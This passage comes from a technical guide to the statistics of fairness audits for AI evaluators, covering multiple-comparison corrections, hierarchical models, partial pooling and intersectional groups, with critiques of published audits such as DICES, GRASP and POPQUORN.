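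The overall test needs the fewest items in both cases, but it does not identify which groups differ. If the overall test is significant, some auditors then compare every pair of groups without correcting for multiple tests. This protects against false positives only if all the groups are equal. If one group really differs, the overall test will probably be significant, and the auditor then runs 36 uncorrected tests among the nine equal groups.

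An auditor concerned about one group can name the comparison in advance and test it without correcting for multiple comparisons. Comparing all pairs of groups makes sense only if every pair matters.

### Why the largest gap is misleading

Audits often summarize many groups by the gap between the best and the worst. Even if all the groups are equal, this gap is positive in almost every sample, because random error makes the estimates differ and the auditor picks the two extremes. Suppose the true agreement is 85% in each of ten groups and the auditor has 100 items per group. The gap between best and worst will average 11 points. An ordinary test that treats those two groups as if they had been chosen in advance would give a p-value of about 0.03 for that gap. A test that accounts for this selection would require a gap of about 16 points for significance. With 1,000 items per group, the average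 gap is still 3.5 points (author's calculations).

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups, the largest distance from the average and the variance between groups. It found that all six exaggerate the true differences, especially when some groups are small. At the time, Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit used the maximum and minimum across groups and gave no measure of uncertainty.

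The variance is the easiest to correct, because its bias has a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average squared standard error

In the example, each group's standard error is 3.6 points, so sampling error adds a variance of about 12.8. If the observed agreement rates have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, their variance is 20.3. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves an estimated variance of 7.5 for the true agreement rates, or a standard deviation of about 2.7 points (author's calculation).

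An ordinary bootstrap does not solve this problem because it adds a second round of sampling error to estimates that already contain one, so the resampled groups differ even more than the observed ones. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds of error, which they call a double correction. On a dataset of US incomes, the uncorrected summaries indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected estimate did not. They also advise against dropping small groups, since that excludes people who may already be marginalized.

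*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a different summary, which counts only the part of each gap that sampling error cannot explain. A group scores 1 if the confidence interval for its gap runs from 1 to 15 points, and 0 if the interval includes zero. The overall score is the average across groups. This prevents developers from retraining a model to remove gaps that were only noise. But a group also scores 0 if the auditor has too little data about it, so a low average may reflect small samples rather than equal treatment.

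### Why significant gaps are exaggerated

Selecting results because they are significant has a similar effect. Suppose the true gap is 5 points and its standard error is 4.5 points, which requires about 140 items per group. An estimate must reach 8.8 points to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 3.8 points too large. Power is about 20%, and these estimates average about 11 points, more than twice the true gap. In an audit with 80% power, they would average 5.6 points (author's calculations).

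Correcting for multiple tests reduces the number of false findings, but in a low-power audit it also makes the significant estimates more exaggerated. With a Bonferroni correction over 10 tests, an estimate has to reach 12.6 points to be significant. Power falls to about 4%, and the significant estimates average 14.5 points (author's calculation).

An auditor should therefore publish the estimates and intervals for all groups, including groups without significant results. Partial pooling reduces the exaggeration directly by pulling extreme estimates from small groups toward the average.

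### Methods for many overlapping groups

Demographic groups often overlap. If an audit tests women, people under 25, and women under 25, a woman under 25 belongs to all three groups. The Bonferroni correction remains valid in this case, but it is stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for the overlap between the three tests.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for the overlap. They measure each group's gap from a target, such as the average performance across everyone. To calculate margins of error that hold for all groups together, they proceed as follows:

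1. Draw a new sample of items from the data, with repeats allowed.
2. For every group, calculate how far its gap in the new sample lies from its gap in the original data, scaled to allow for the size of the group.
3. Record the largest of these scaled distances.
4. Repeat many times and take the value that 95% of the recorded distances do not exceed. Converted back to each group's scale, it gives that group's margin of error.

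Estimates for groups that share items tend to err in the same direction, and the resampling reproduces this automatically. Without the scaling, an earlier version of the method in the same paper gave margins that were useful only for the largest groups.

Cherian and Candès use these margins to certify that a model performs adequately for particular groups. Because a false certificate could conceal harm, they control the family-wise error rate. In one simulation, they tried to certify a model's accuracy over overlapping ranges of a variable, with a permitted error rate of 10%. Of the ranges that truly met the standard, the method certified 15% with 100 observations, 43% with 400 and 74% with 1,600. The margins should have held for all ranges at once in 90% of trials, but with 400 observations or fewer they held in only 81% to 85%.

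They consider errors less serious when the goal is to flag groups that a model serves badly, so they control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They prove that the procedure works in large samples if the groups don't overlap or if the metric has only two values, such as whether an evaluator's label matches the human label. The proof assumes the target is known in advance, but in their simulations the false discovery rate stayed well below its limit even when they estimated the target. They applied the method to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend, and looked for groups whose false positive rate exceeded the average by more than 5 percentage points. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, not just the young Black defendants at the center of earlier debate.

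Tang and colleagues replace the bootstrap with empirical likelihood, which gives every observation a weight and measures how unequal the weights must be for the weighted data to show a particular gap. A gap that requires very unequal weights is implausible. The resulting statistic follows a known distribution in large samples, so the method needs no resampling. In simulations with 2 to 10 groups and 2,000 to 8,000 observations, its 95% confidence regions contained the true gaps in 94% to 95% of trials, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. However, the simulations used the earlier, unscaled version of the bootstrap, not the one that Cherian and Candès recommend.

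The empirical-likelihood method issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever its test fails to find a gap. This is much weaker than certification under Cherian and Candès's method, which requires evidence that performance meets a standard, as an equivalence test would.

### Simulated power with 26 groups

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published a tolerance-based method with separate tests for certifying violations and for screening. They simulated audits in which 26 groups shared 1,000 observations, or about 38 per group, with a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%. The table shows results for normally distributed data, using the more sensitive of their two screening tests.

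| True gap in every group | Certification test | Screening test |
|---|---|---|
| No gap: audits with a false flag | 0% | 30% |
| Exactly at the tolerance: audits with a false flag | 5% | 90% |
| 0.20 above the tolerance: violations found | 12% | 46% |
| 0.35 above the tolerance: violations found | 62% | 79% |
| 0.50 above the tolerance: violations found | 91% | 95% |

For an evaluator with 85% agreement, a violation 0.50 standard deviations above the tolerance is a total gap of about 27 percentage points (author's rough conversion). An audit with 38 items per group can therefore reliably certify only very large violations. The screening test detects smaller ones, but so many of its flags may be false that each needs to be checked with new data. The error rates are approximate because each comes from only 100 simulated audits.

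The certification test was only slightly more powerful than an ordinary t-test on these data. Its advantage was larger on skewed data, where in one setting it detected 60% of violations, compared with 28% for the t-test. The certification test's power also depended on how many other groups were in violation. In normally distributed data with gaps 0.25 above the tolerance, it detected 29% of violations when all 26 groups were in violation, but 19% when only half were.

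### Shuffling the raters

These methods treat observations as independent, so they suit item groups but not groups of raters who each judge many items. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses a permutation test that keeps each person's ratings together. It measures agreement among raters rather than agreement with an evaluator. It divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

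To test the result, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters and count how often the shuffled value is more extreme than the real one. Each shuffled group has as many raters as the real group, so the test accounts for group size.

The p-values are too small for a two-sided test. If the observed value is above the median of the shuffled values, the researchers count only the shuffles with values above the observed one, and if it is below the median, they count only those with values below it. When no real difference exists, such a p-value falls below 0.05 in about 10% of tests instead of 5% (author's calculation). Doubling the p-value would correct this.

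On DICES, the researchers tested 20 groups defined by age, gender, race, or race and gender together. They excluded 19 of the 123 raters as unreliable, leaving 104. For the main measures of agreement, 17 of 60 results had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about six with this type of p-value (author's count and calculation). Nearly all of the 17 lost significance after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Many more results remained significant after correction on D3code, which has over 4,000 raters.

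GRASP also ranks demographic categories by the highest value among their groups, to help researchers decide which kinds of diversity to prioritize when recruiting raters. This maximum has the same bias as the gap between best and worst. On DICES, the combination of race and gender ranked above race alone, with a maximum of 1.26 against 1.14. But the combination divides the raters into ten groups instead of five, and the 1.26 comes from a group of nine White men. More and smaller groups would produce a higher maximum even if gender made no difference.

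An auditor can adapt the test to check many rater groups for gaps in agreement with an evaluator. After each shuffle, the auditor calculates each group's gap from the remaining raters, divides it by its standard error and records only the largest result. A group's gap in the unshuffled data, also divided by its standard error, is significant if it exceeds 95% of the recorded values. If the groups do not differ, this keeps the chance of any false flag at 5%. The method also accounts for overlap between groups, as Cherian and Candès's bootstrap does.

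### Whether to correct exploratory results

Researchers disagree about whether to correct for multiple tests in exploratory work. Without a correction, a study that examines dozens of groups will almost certainly report some differences that don't exist. But correcting may cause the study to miss real differences, especially in small groups, where power is already low. Prabhakaran and colleagues reported significance both with and without a correction, and limited how many combinations of groups they examined, to reduce the risk of finding patterns by chance.

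Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) chose not to correct for multiple testing in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*. They applied the GRASP measures to 726 people's ratings of how offensive YouTube comments on US news channels were. They defined 11 groups by political affiliation, gender or both, and calculated seven measures for each, which required 77 tests. They argue that in exploratory research p-values are useful as a relative measure, because they show which differences stand out most from those between random groups of the same size.

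Such results can be unstable. When the researchers removed 25 raters with low quality scores and reran the analysis, seven results became significant and seven lost significance. They note that this is about as many as chance would produce and warn against reading the p-values as tests in the usual sense. Agreement (Krippendorff's α) among Democratic women rose from 0.17 to 0.31, although the filter removed only eight Democrats, counting both men and women.

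This is a reasonable way to choose what to study next, but conclusions need stronger evidence. One of the paper's main findings is that Republicans agree least among themselves, but none of the results for Republicans as a whole was significant in the main dataset, even without a correction. The paper also suggests that political independents could stand in for Democrats and Republicans when the budget is limited. If a developer followed that advice and the difference was due to chance, the panel could misrepresent both parties.

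Uncorrected results are most useful when the study reports how many tests it ran and publishes all the results, so readers can judge how many findings chance might explain. A claim that an evaluator serves a particular group worse should rest on a corrected test or on new data. When the possible groups are too numerous to list, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the dataset in two. The auditor searches one part freely for groups with large gaps, then tests only those groups on the other part. The search doesn't bias the test, but each part has fewer items, so the audit needs a larger sample to detect the same gap.

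## Hierarchical models for small and overlapping groups

Correcting for many tests limits false findings but leaves small groups with wide intervals and little power. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, estimates all the groups together, so the estimate for each small group also uses data from the others. It can also separate differences between groups from differences between individual raters and items.

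### A multilevel model of agreement

Suppose two or more rater groups judge the same items, and the auditor records whether the evaluator's label matches each rating. If p is the probability of a match, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.73 for 85% agreement and 1.39 for 80%. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add effects together without predicting a probability above 100%:

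log-odds of a match = α + β(group) + u(rater) + v(item) + w(group, item)

The intercept, α, sets the overall level of agreement. The group effect, β, is a group's difference from that level and is the term the auditor wants to estimate. The variance formula for the gap is based on the rater effect (u), item effect (v) and group-by-item effect (w). The model needs no separate residual because a yes-or-no outcome is already random given its probability.

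The rater, item and group-by-item effects are random effects. The model treats them as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero and estimates the standard deviation of each distribution. At 85% agreement, a standard deviation of 0.63 for the rater effects corresponds to about 8 percentage points, the value used in the earlier examples.

For item groups, β belongs to the item's group, and a rater-by-group effect replaces w.

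Leaving out the rater effect makes the standard error of the gap far too small, and the underestimate gets worse as more items are collected. If 20 raters per group all judge the same items, with the variances used earlier, the correct standard error is 2.6 points for 500 items and 2.5 for 2,000, but a model without the rater effect gives about 0.6 and 0.3. Leaving out the group-by-item effect causes a similar underestimate when there are many raters and few items. With 500 raters per group and 20 items, it lowers the standard error from 2.3 points to 0.7 (author's calculations).

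*LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of Google's Gemini as a tutor, uses hierarchical regressions for this reason, since each expert assessed each system several times.

The auditor should convert the coefficients from log-odds to percentages before publication. If α corresponds to 85% agreement for a typical rater and item, average agreement across all raters and items may be only about 80% (author's calculation with plausible variances), because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear. The auditor should therefore use the fitted model to predict agreement for many raters and items in each group, average the predictions by group, and report the gap in percentage points.

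### Partial pooling

In the model above, the auditor can estimate each group effect separately or treat the group effects, too, as draws from a common distribution. The second choice produces partial pooling, which is simplest to calculate with percentages and normal distributions.

Let y be a group's observed agreement, with standard error s, and θ its true agreement. Suppose the true values for all groups are normally distributed around an average μ with standard deviation τ. There are now two sources of information about θ: the group's own data, with variance s², and the other groups, with variance τ². The best estimate weights each by the inverse of its variance:

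estimate = (y/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by s²τ² gives

estimate = w × y + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The weight w on the group's own result is close to 1 when s is small and close to 0 when s is large. The standard error of the estimate is s√w.

In the next example, average agreement is 85%, and true agreement varies between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points. The evaluator matches 78% of labels in both a large group and a small one (author's calculations, here and in the rest of this subsection).

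| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,000 | 50 |
| Standard error | 0.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Weight on the group's own result | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Estimate after pooling | 78.5% | 83.2% |
| 95% interval without pooling | 76.4% to 79.6% | 68.1% to 87.9% |
| 95% interval with pooling | 76.9% to 80.0% | 78.1% to 88.2% |

Pooling hardly changes the large group's estimate but moves the small group's most of the way to the average. If the assumptions hold, it reduces the typical error for a group of 50 items from 5.0 points to 2.6. Pooling also removes most extreme false gaps. Without it, a group of 50 items whose true agreement is exactly average has about a 1 in 18 chance of appearing at least 8 points below average. With pooling, the group's observed agreement would have to be about 31 points below average to produce an estimate that low, which practically never happens.

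For rater groups, s has to include the variation between raters. If raters' agreement rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the weight for a group of ten raters cannot exceed 0.58, however many items they judge.

Pooling can hide a real gap. Suppose true agreement in the small group is 75%, 10 points below average. The pooled estimate will average 82.4%, and its 95% interval will exclude the overall average only about 6% of the time. A separate test of that group would detect the gap about half the time. Collecting more data from the small group reduces this problem; with 500 items, the pooled estimate would average 77.2%. In many audits the small groups are the minorities that the audit is supposed to protect, and a table that shows only pooled estimates would make the evaluator look fairer to them than it is. Auditors should publish the unpooled estimates and the group sizes next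 to the pooled ones.

Pooled estimates also understate how much groups differ. With ten groups of 100 items each, the true gap between the best and worst groups would average about 9 points, compared with about 14 in the raw estimates and 6 in the pooled estimates. An auditor measuring how unequal the groups are should report the estimate of τ with its interval.

### Intersectional groups

Intersectional groups, which combine two or more characteristics such as race and gender, quickly become very small. Two genders, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, so the 123 raters in DICES would average about four per combination.

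Testing each combination separately has little chance of detecting a disadvantage in groups that small. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 30% of the whole population receives an unfavorable decision, at least six members of a group of ten must receive one before their test can show a disadvantage. If the overall rate is 50%, at least nine must.

A model can instead build each combination from main effects and an interaction:

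group effect = β(race) + β(gender) + γ(race, gender)

The main effects are the average differences by race and by gender. The interaction, γ, is the part of a group's difference that the main effects don't account for. Suppose agreement is 5 points lower for Black raters and 3 points lower for women. Without an interaction, it would be 8 points lower for Black women. If it is actually 14 points lower, the interaction is −6 points.

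Pooling the interactions pulls a small group's estimate toward the value its main effects predict, which is usually a better guess than the overall average. If the interactions have a standard deviation of 3 points and the standard error for Black women is 4 points, the weight on their estimated interaction is 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36. The estimated interaction becomes −2.2 points, and the estimated difference for Black women becomes 10.2 points instead of 14 (author's calculation, which treats the main effects as known).

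An interaction needs far more data than a main effect. With two characteristics and n items in each of the four combinations, a main effect compares one half of the data with the other, and its variance is σ²/n. The interaction is a difference between two differences:

γ = (women in group A − men in group A) − (women in group B − men in group B)

The interaction estimate adds up the errors of all four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many items, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. For the usual comparison of 85% with 80%, detecting a main effect of 5 points takes about 1,800 items in total, an interaction of 5 points about 7,200, and an interaction of 2.5 points about 28,900. The same factor applies to raters, so detecting a 5-point interaction between two rater characteristics would take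 at least 320 raters, or 80 per combination, compared with about 80 in total for a main effect (author's calculations).

Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale. Suppose agreement is 90% for people with neither of two characteristics, 80% for people with either one, and 64% for people with both. In percentage points, the interaction is −6, because two drops of 10 points would give 70% rather than 64%. On the log-odds scale there is no interaction, because each characteristic multiplies the odds of agreement by 4/9 (author's calculation). A claim that people at an intersection face a special disadvantage should therefore state which scale it uses.

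### A multilevel study of the DICES ratings

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, used multilevel models to study who calls a chatbot conversation unsafe. Their data came from 252 raters in the United States and India and covered 1,340 conversations. It was collected in three phases, the third of which covered the 350 conversations of the DICES dataset discussed earlier. The study compared people's ratings with each other rather than with an evaluator's labels, but an auditor could fit the same models with "the evaluator's label matches this rating" as the outcome.

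The raters included 48 White, 46 South Asian, 36 Latine, 30 Black, 24 East Asian, 11 multiracial and 10 Indigenous people, and 44 did not report their race. Each rating was safe, unsure or unsafe. The simplest model contained only random effects for raters and conversations. A second added race, gender, age, education and phase, and a third added interactions between race and each of the other variables. Where an expert had rated how harmful a conversation was, parallel models used that rating instead of phase.

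The table gives some of the results. Values above 1 mean that the group, or the combination, was more likely to rate conversations as unsafe. The paper calls these values odds ratios, but they come from a probit model, which is similar to a logistic model, so they indicate only direction and relative size.

| Term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Model without interactions** | | |
| South Asian compared with White | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
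| Indigenous compared with White | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| East Asian compared with White | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| **Interactions with race** | | |
| East Asian × woman | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.93 |
| South Asian × woman | 1.56 | 0.87 to 2.83 |
| Indigenous × woman | 1.13 | 0.34 to 3.77 |
| Multiracial × phase 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 to 29.6 |
| **Interactions in the model with harm ratings** | | |
| Indigenous × degree of harm | 1.25 | 1.03 to 1.53 |
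| Indigenous × high school or less | 3.12 | 0.79 to 15.7 |

Homan and colleagues conclude that race has strong effects in combination with gender and other factors but no clear effect by itself. The second part conflicts with their own model without interactions, in which three racial groups differ clearly from White raters. The confusion probably comes from what a main effect means in a model with interactions. The "South Asian" term in their model with interactions compares South Asian and White men with a college education in phase 1, so it is not an average over all South Asian raters.

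The evidence for the interactions is also weak. Of the seven interactions between race and gender, only the one for East Asian women has an interval that excludes 1. The paper calls the effect of education among Indigenous raters striking, but the estimate comes from ten people split by education, and its interval runs from a modest effect in one direction to a very large effect in the other. The finding that Indigenous raters are more sensitive to harmful conversations is better supported. Their estimated probability of an unsafe rating rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the probabilities for White raters differed by only 11 percentage points. Still, ten people is a small sample for a category that includes Native Hawaiians, Alaska Natives and Indigenous Mexicans.

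Another finding is that South Asian raters reacted much more strongly than White raters to the third phase, which contained more unsafe conversations. But that phase recruited only in the United States, and the models have no term for country, so the comparison may largely be between people living in India and Americans of South Asian descent.

Homan and colleagues also compared how well the models predict ratings left out of the fitting, using a score where higher is better. In the models with harm ratings, adding all the interactions with race improved the score by 4, from −26,514 to −26,510. Letting sensitivity to harm vary by rater had improved it by 39. Homan and colleagues give no standard errors for these differences, but they acknowledge that the models with and without interactions predict about equally well. The score improved by about 9,000 between the simplest model of the full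 data and the one with demographics. Demographics can't explain a jump that large, because the simplest model already had an effect for every rater. The jump probably arose because the fitting software drops incomplete records, including those of the 44 raters who did not report their race.

### Demographics or individuals

The DICES models also show roughly how much raters vary within a group. In the model without interactions, two people with the same demographic profile typically differ by about 1.0 on the model's underlying scale. The average South Asian and White raters differ by 1.1, women and men by 0.2, and Black and White raters by 0.1 (author's calculations from the published estimates). An auditor therefore learns much more from knowing which individual gave a rating than from knowing that person's gender.

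In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale by training language models to predict individual ratings. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in the United States. They trained Llama 3 8B on the text alone, or on the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, a number identifying the rater, or both. They repeated each training run 30 times.

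When the test texts were new but the raters were familiar, demographics improved the predictions a little and each rater's identifying number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. When the raters were new, demographics gave a negligible improvement over the text alone.

A further analysis explains the contradiction. Demographic information helped mainly for raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data, because that combination identified them as an ID number would. For raters with common profiles, Orlikowski and colleagues found no consistent or substantial gain. The model had apparently learned to recognize individual raters but had learned very little about groups.

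This is evidence about prediction, and a demographic difference too weak to improve prediction can still matter for fairness. Suppose an evaluator agrees with 85% of one group's ratings and 80% of another's, and raters' agreement rates within each group have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Group membership then explains only about 9% of the variation in agreement rates between raters and 0.4% of the variation in whether the evaluator matches a single rating (author's calculation for equal groups). Adding group membership would barely improve a predictive model, but many auditors would want to find a five-point gap in how often the evaluator agrees with each group.

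The results may also depend on the data and the kind of model. Orlikowski and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions and identifying numbers made them worse. In their own study, Orlikowski and colleagues worked mainly with one model family and only four characteristics. Attitudes or experiences directly related to the task might predict more.

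### Hierarchical models for AI evaluators

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published two papers that apply these methods to AI evaluation, along with open-source software. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) models the success rates of language models on test questions grouped by subject and broader domain. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock et al., 2025) extends the approach to AI evaluators, called "autograders" in the paper.

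Dubois and colleagues treat the evaluator as one more grader alongside the humans. In their basic model, each score depends on the grader and on the language model that wrote the answer, so a single analysis estimates both the evaluator's bias and the quality of the answers. When there are several graders, each has its own severity, drawn from a distribution for humans or one for AI evaluators. Partial pooling then gives usable estimates for graders who scored few answers. Researchers can add terms to test whether an evaluator favors longer answers or answers from its own model family.

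The framework can also explain a poor agreement score. In one example, Krippendorff's α between humans and AI evaluators was below zero. Dubois and colleagues simulated new scores from the fitted model to get an interval for α, then removed each grader's average severity and simulated again. Agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from some graders being consistently stricter than others. All the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but don't test it on real evaluators. A newer version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also uses simulated examples.

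To use this framework in a fairness audit, the auditor would replace the two types of grader with demographic groups of raters. The severity terms would measure rating differences, but these do not establish an agreement gap. The auditor would also need terms for how each group and the evaluator judge particular items. The auditor would then have to check whether the evaluator's pattern across items resembles one group's more than another's. The model of matches at the start of this section is simpler if the evaluator and the raters use the same labels.

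*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler ways of calculating uncertainty. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. Some of that stability comes from pooling, which keeps estimates near the average when data are scarce, so a stable estimate for a small group can still be wrong.

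Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one, which is a risky rule for fairness audits. An evaluator with an interval of 84% to 86% in a large group and 70% to 95% in a small one would count as equally good for both, although the gap could be around 15 points. Dubois and colleagues use a better rule, which works like an equivalence test with a suggested margin of ±0.18 in log-odds, or about 2.3 percentage points at 85% agreement and 4.5 at 50% (author's calculation).

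Putting all groups in a single model doesn't by itself reduce false findings, though Luettgau and colleagues also argue that such a model needs no correction for multiple tests. The reduction comes from partial pooling, which draws the estimates for small groups toward the others. Homan and colleagues pooled the effects of raters and conversations but gave each demographic term its own fixed prior, so their model did not pool the demographic estimates. Those dozens of estimates are as exposed to chance findings as separate tests would be.

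### Priors, few groups and convergence

These studies all use Bayesian models, which need a prior for every unknown quantity. A prior is a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. As with the Dirichlet–multinomial method, the prior matters most in small groups.

The most important prior in an audit is the one for τ, the spread between groups. In their first two examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of its probability on a spread below 0.2 in log-odds. Their groups contained hundreds or thousands of questions, enough for the data to outweigh the prior. An auditor who used the same prior for small demographic groups would be assuming that agreement hardly varies between them. If the spread were 0.1, or about 1.3 points at 85% agreement, the small group in the earlier example would get a weight of only 0.06, and its estimated agreement would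 be 84.6% instead of the observed 78% (author's calculation). Dubois and colleagues' prior for the spread between graders puts half its probability above 1.0, which allows much larger differences. An auditor should report the results under several priors and say whether any gap appears under only some of them.

An estimate can also come from the prior alone and be mistaken for a finding. In the DICES study, the interaction between multiracial raters and phase 2 has an estimate of exactly 1.00 and an interval from 0.04 to 29.6. A model returns a result like this when the data contain no information about a term, and in this case probably no multiracial raters took part in that phase. The interval is narrower than the prior stated in the paper would give, so the models may have used a different prior.

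With few groups, the data cannot determine τ. Even if the auditor knew each group's true agreement exactly, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three groups, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten (author's calculation). Partial pooling therefore helps little in comparing men with women, but it can work well for ten racial groups or 30 intersectional ones. A minimum group size is still sensible. Arawjo's software, for example, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

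The software estimates Bayesian models by drawing thousands of random samples, usually in four separate runs called chains. The result is reliable only if the chains converge on the same distribution. A common check is R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Homan and colleagues required a value below 1.01 and at least 1,000 effectively independent samples. They report that their largest models took days to run and that failure to converge was fairly common. Luettgau and colleagues also look for divergences, warnings that the sampler could not follow the shape of the distribution. Divergences often appear in hierarchical models, and rewriting each group effect as an average plus a standardized deviation multiplied by τ can reduce them. If the warnings remain, the auditor should simplify the model, for example by dropping interactions, but keep the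 rater effect.

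## Published audits that group the raters

Movva and colleagues had five language models rate the safety of the 350 DICES conversations, and compared the results with ratings from 112 of the original 123 human raters. The 11 they left out had disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. GPT-4's scores had the highest correlation, 0.61, with the share of raters who called each conversation unsafe. This audit and the others described below tested models released in 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, though their designs are still useful.

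### Ten groups of about eleven people

The raters fell into ten groups by race and gender. Movva and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of every conversation and correlated the averages with GPT-4's scores. They then shuffled the demographic labels among the raters 5,000 times and recalculated the correlations, to see what correlations random groups of the same size would produce. Because they were testing ten groups, they used 99% intervals, which keep the family-wise error rate at or below about 10%.

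No group's correlation fell outside its interval. For Latinx women, the interval ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so GPT-4 could have agreed with them noticeably more or less than with other people without the test detecting it. Movva and colleagues call the dataset underpowered for this question and say their results do not disprove meaningful differences.

Shuffling also deals with attenuation. When Movva and colleagues split the panel into random halves, the two averages correlated at 0.95, which implies a reliability of about 0.25 for a single rating. GPT-4's correlation with the whole panel was 0.61, so its correlation with a typical group of 11 should be about 0.55 (author's calculations). That is close to the middle of the interval for Latinx women. An auditor who compared each group's correlation with 0.61 would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 agreed less with nearly every group.

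The paper also reports how much individuals differ, which is enough for a power calculation. The raters' individual correlations with GPT-4 have a standard deviation of 0.107. If each person's correlation counts as one measurement, the difference between two groups of R raters has a standard error of 0.107 × √(2/R). The rest follows from the earlier formulas (author's calculations, here and in the next three paragraphs):

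- With 11 raters per group, the standard error is 0.046 and the minimum detectable gap is 2.80 × 0.046, or about 0.13.
- A true gap of 0.05 would be significant only about 19% of the time.
- Detecting a gap of 0.05 with 80% power takes 2 × 2.80² × 0.107² / 0.05², or about 72 raters per group.
- With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, it takes about 122 raters per group, or more than 1,200 people in all.

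These figures are approximate. They assume that the 112 raters split evenly into ten groups with the same spread. They compare averages of individual correlations, whereas Movva and colleagues correlated GPT-4 with group averages, which gives higher values. The standard deviation already includes chance variation from using only 350 conversations, but the calculation leaves out group-by-item effects, which would increase the number of raters needed. For groups of 11, the critical value should be about 2.09 instead of 1.96.

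The published interval provides a check. It extends 0.10 on either side of its center, which implies a standard error of about 0.039. A test at the 1% level would have 80% power if a group's true correlation were about 0.13 above or below that of a random group. This comparison is slightly different, but it leads to the same conclusion about what the data could detect.

Movva and colleagues also found that raters often varied more within a group than across the whole panel, and took this as a sign that race and gender do not fully explain agreement with GPT-4. The standard deviations within groups ranged from 0.075 for Latinx women to 0.132 for Asian men. But with 11 people per group, estimates would typically range from about 0.07 to 0.14 even if the true value were 0.107 in every group. If average agreement differed by 0.05 between one half of the groups and the other, the standard deviation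 within groups would still be 0.104, compared with 0.107 across the whole panel, so this comparison is not evidence against a gap of that size.

Movva and colleagues contrast their null result with the GRASP analysis, which found some differences in how the groups rate the same conversations. The two results are compatible because groups can differ in their ratings without there being an agreement gap.

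### Two conflicting citations

Later papers described this null result in opposite ways. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, write that the study revealed "significant demographic disparities" in how well GPT-4 correlates with different groups, but the study found no significant disparity.

Alipour and colleagues summarize it in a table of earlier research as "no clear demographic alignment". The summary is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that GPT-4 agreed about equally well with every group, which the data could not show. Stating the minimum detectable gap next to the null result, ideally in the abstract, would make both misreadings less likely.

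### Two audits of the same ratings

Several audits have used POPQUORN, the dataset with raters chosen to match the US population, and reached different conclusions. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, tested nine models on the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments and the politeness of 3,718 emails. They report that most models' predictions were closer to White people's ratings than to those of Black or Asian people, and they report a minor bias toward women's ratings of politeness. Schäfer and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude on the same two tasks and also found that the models were closer to White raters than to Black raters, but they found no significant effect of gender.

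Both papers measured the distance in points between the model's score and the human rating on a five-point scale, and used regression to test whether the distance differed between groups. Their methods differ in two ways:

- Sun and colleagues compared each prediction with a group's average rating of the item. Their regression has a random effect for items but none for raters.
- Schäfer and colleagues drew three ratings per item at random and compared each prediction with the individual ratings. This gave them 4,500 ratings of offensiveness and 11,151 of politeness. Their regression has random effects for both items and raters, and adjusts for age, occupation and education.

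The table compares the results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Positive values mean the model was farther from the first group than from the second. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Comparison | Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 | Schäfer and colleagues, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, women and men | −0.036 (0.019) | 0.00 (0.04) |
| Offensiveness, Black and White | 0.222 (0.031) | 0.22 (0.06) |
| Offensiveness, Asian and White | 0.219 (0.035) | 0.09 (0.08) |
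| Politeness, women and men | −0.065 (0.012) | −0.05 (0.03) |
| Politeness, Black and White | 0.106 (0.017) | 0.14 (0.05) |
| Politeness, Asian and White | 0.172 (0.021) | −0.08 (0.07) |

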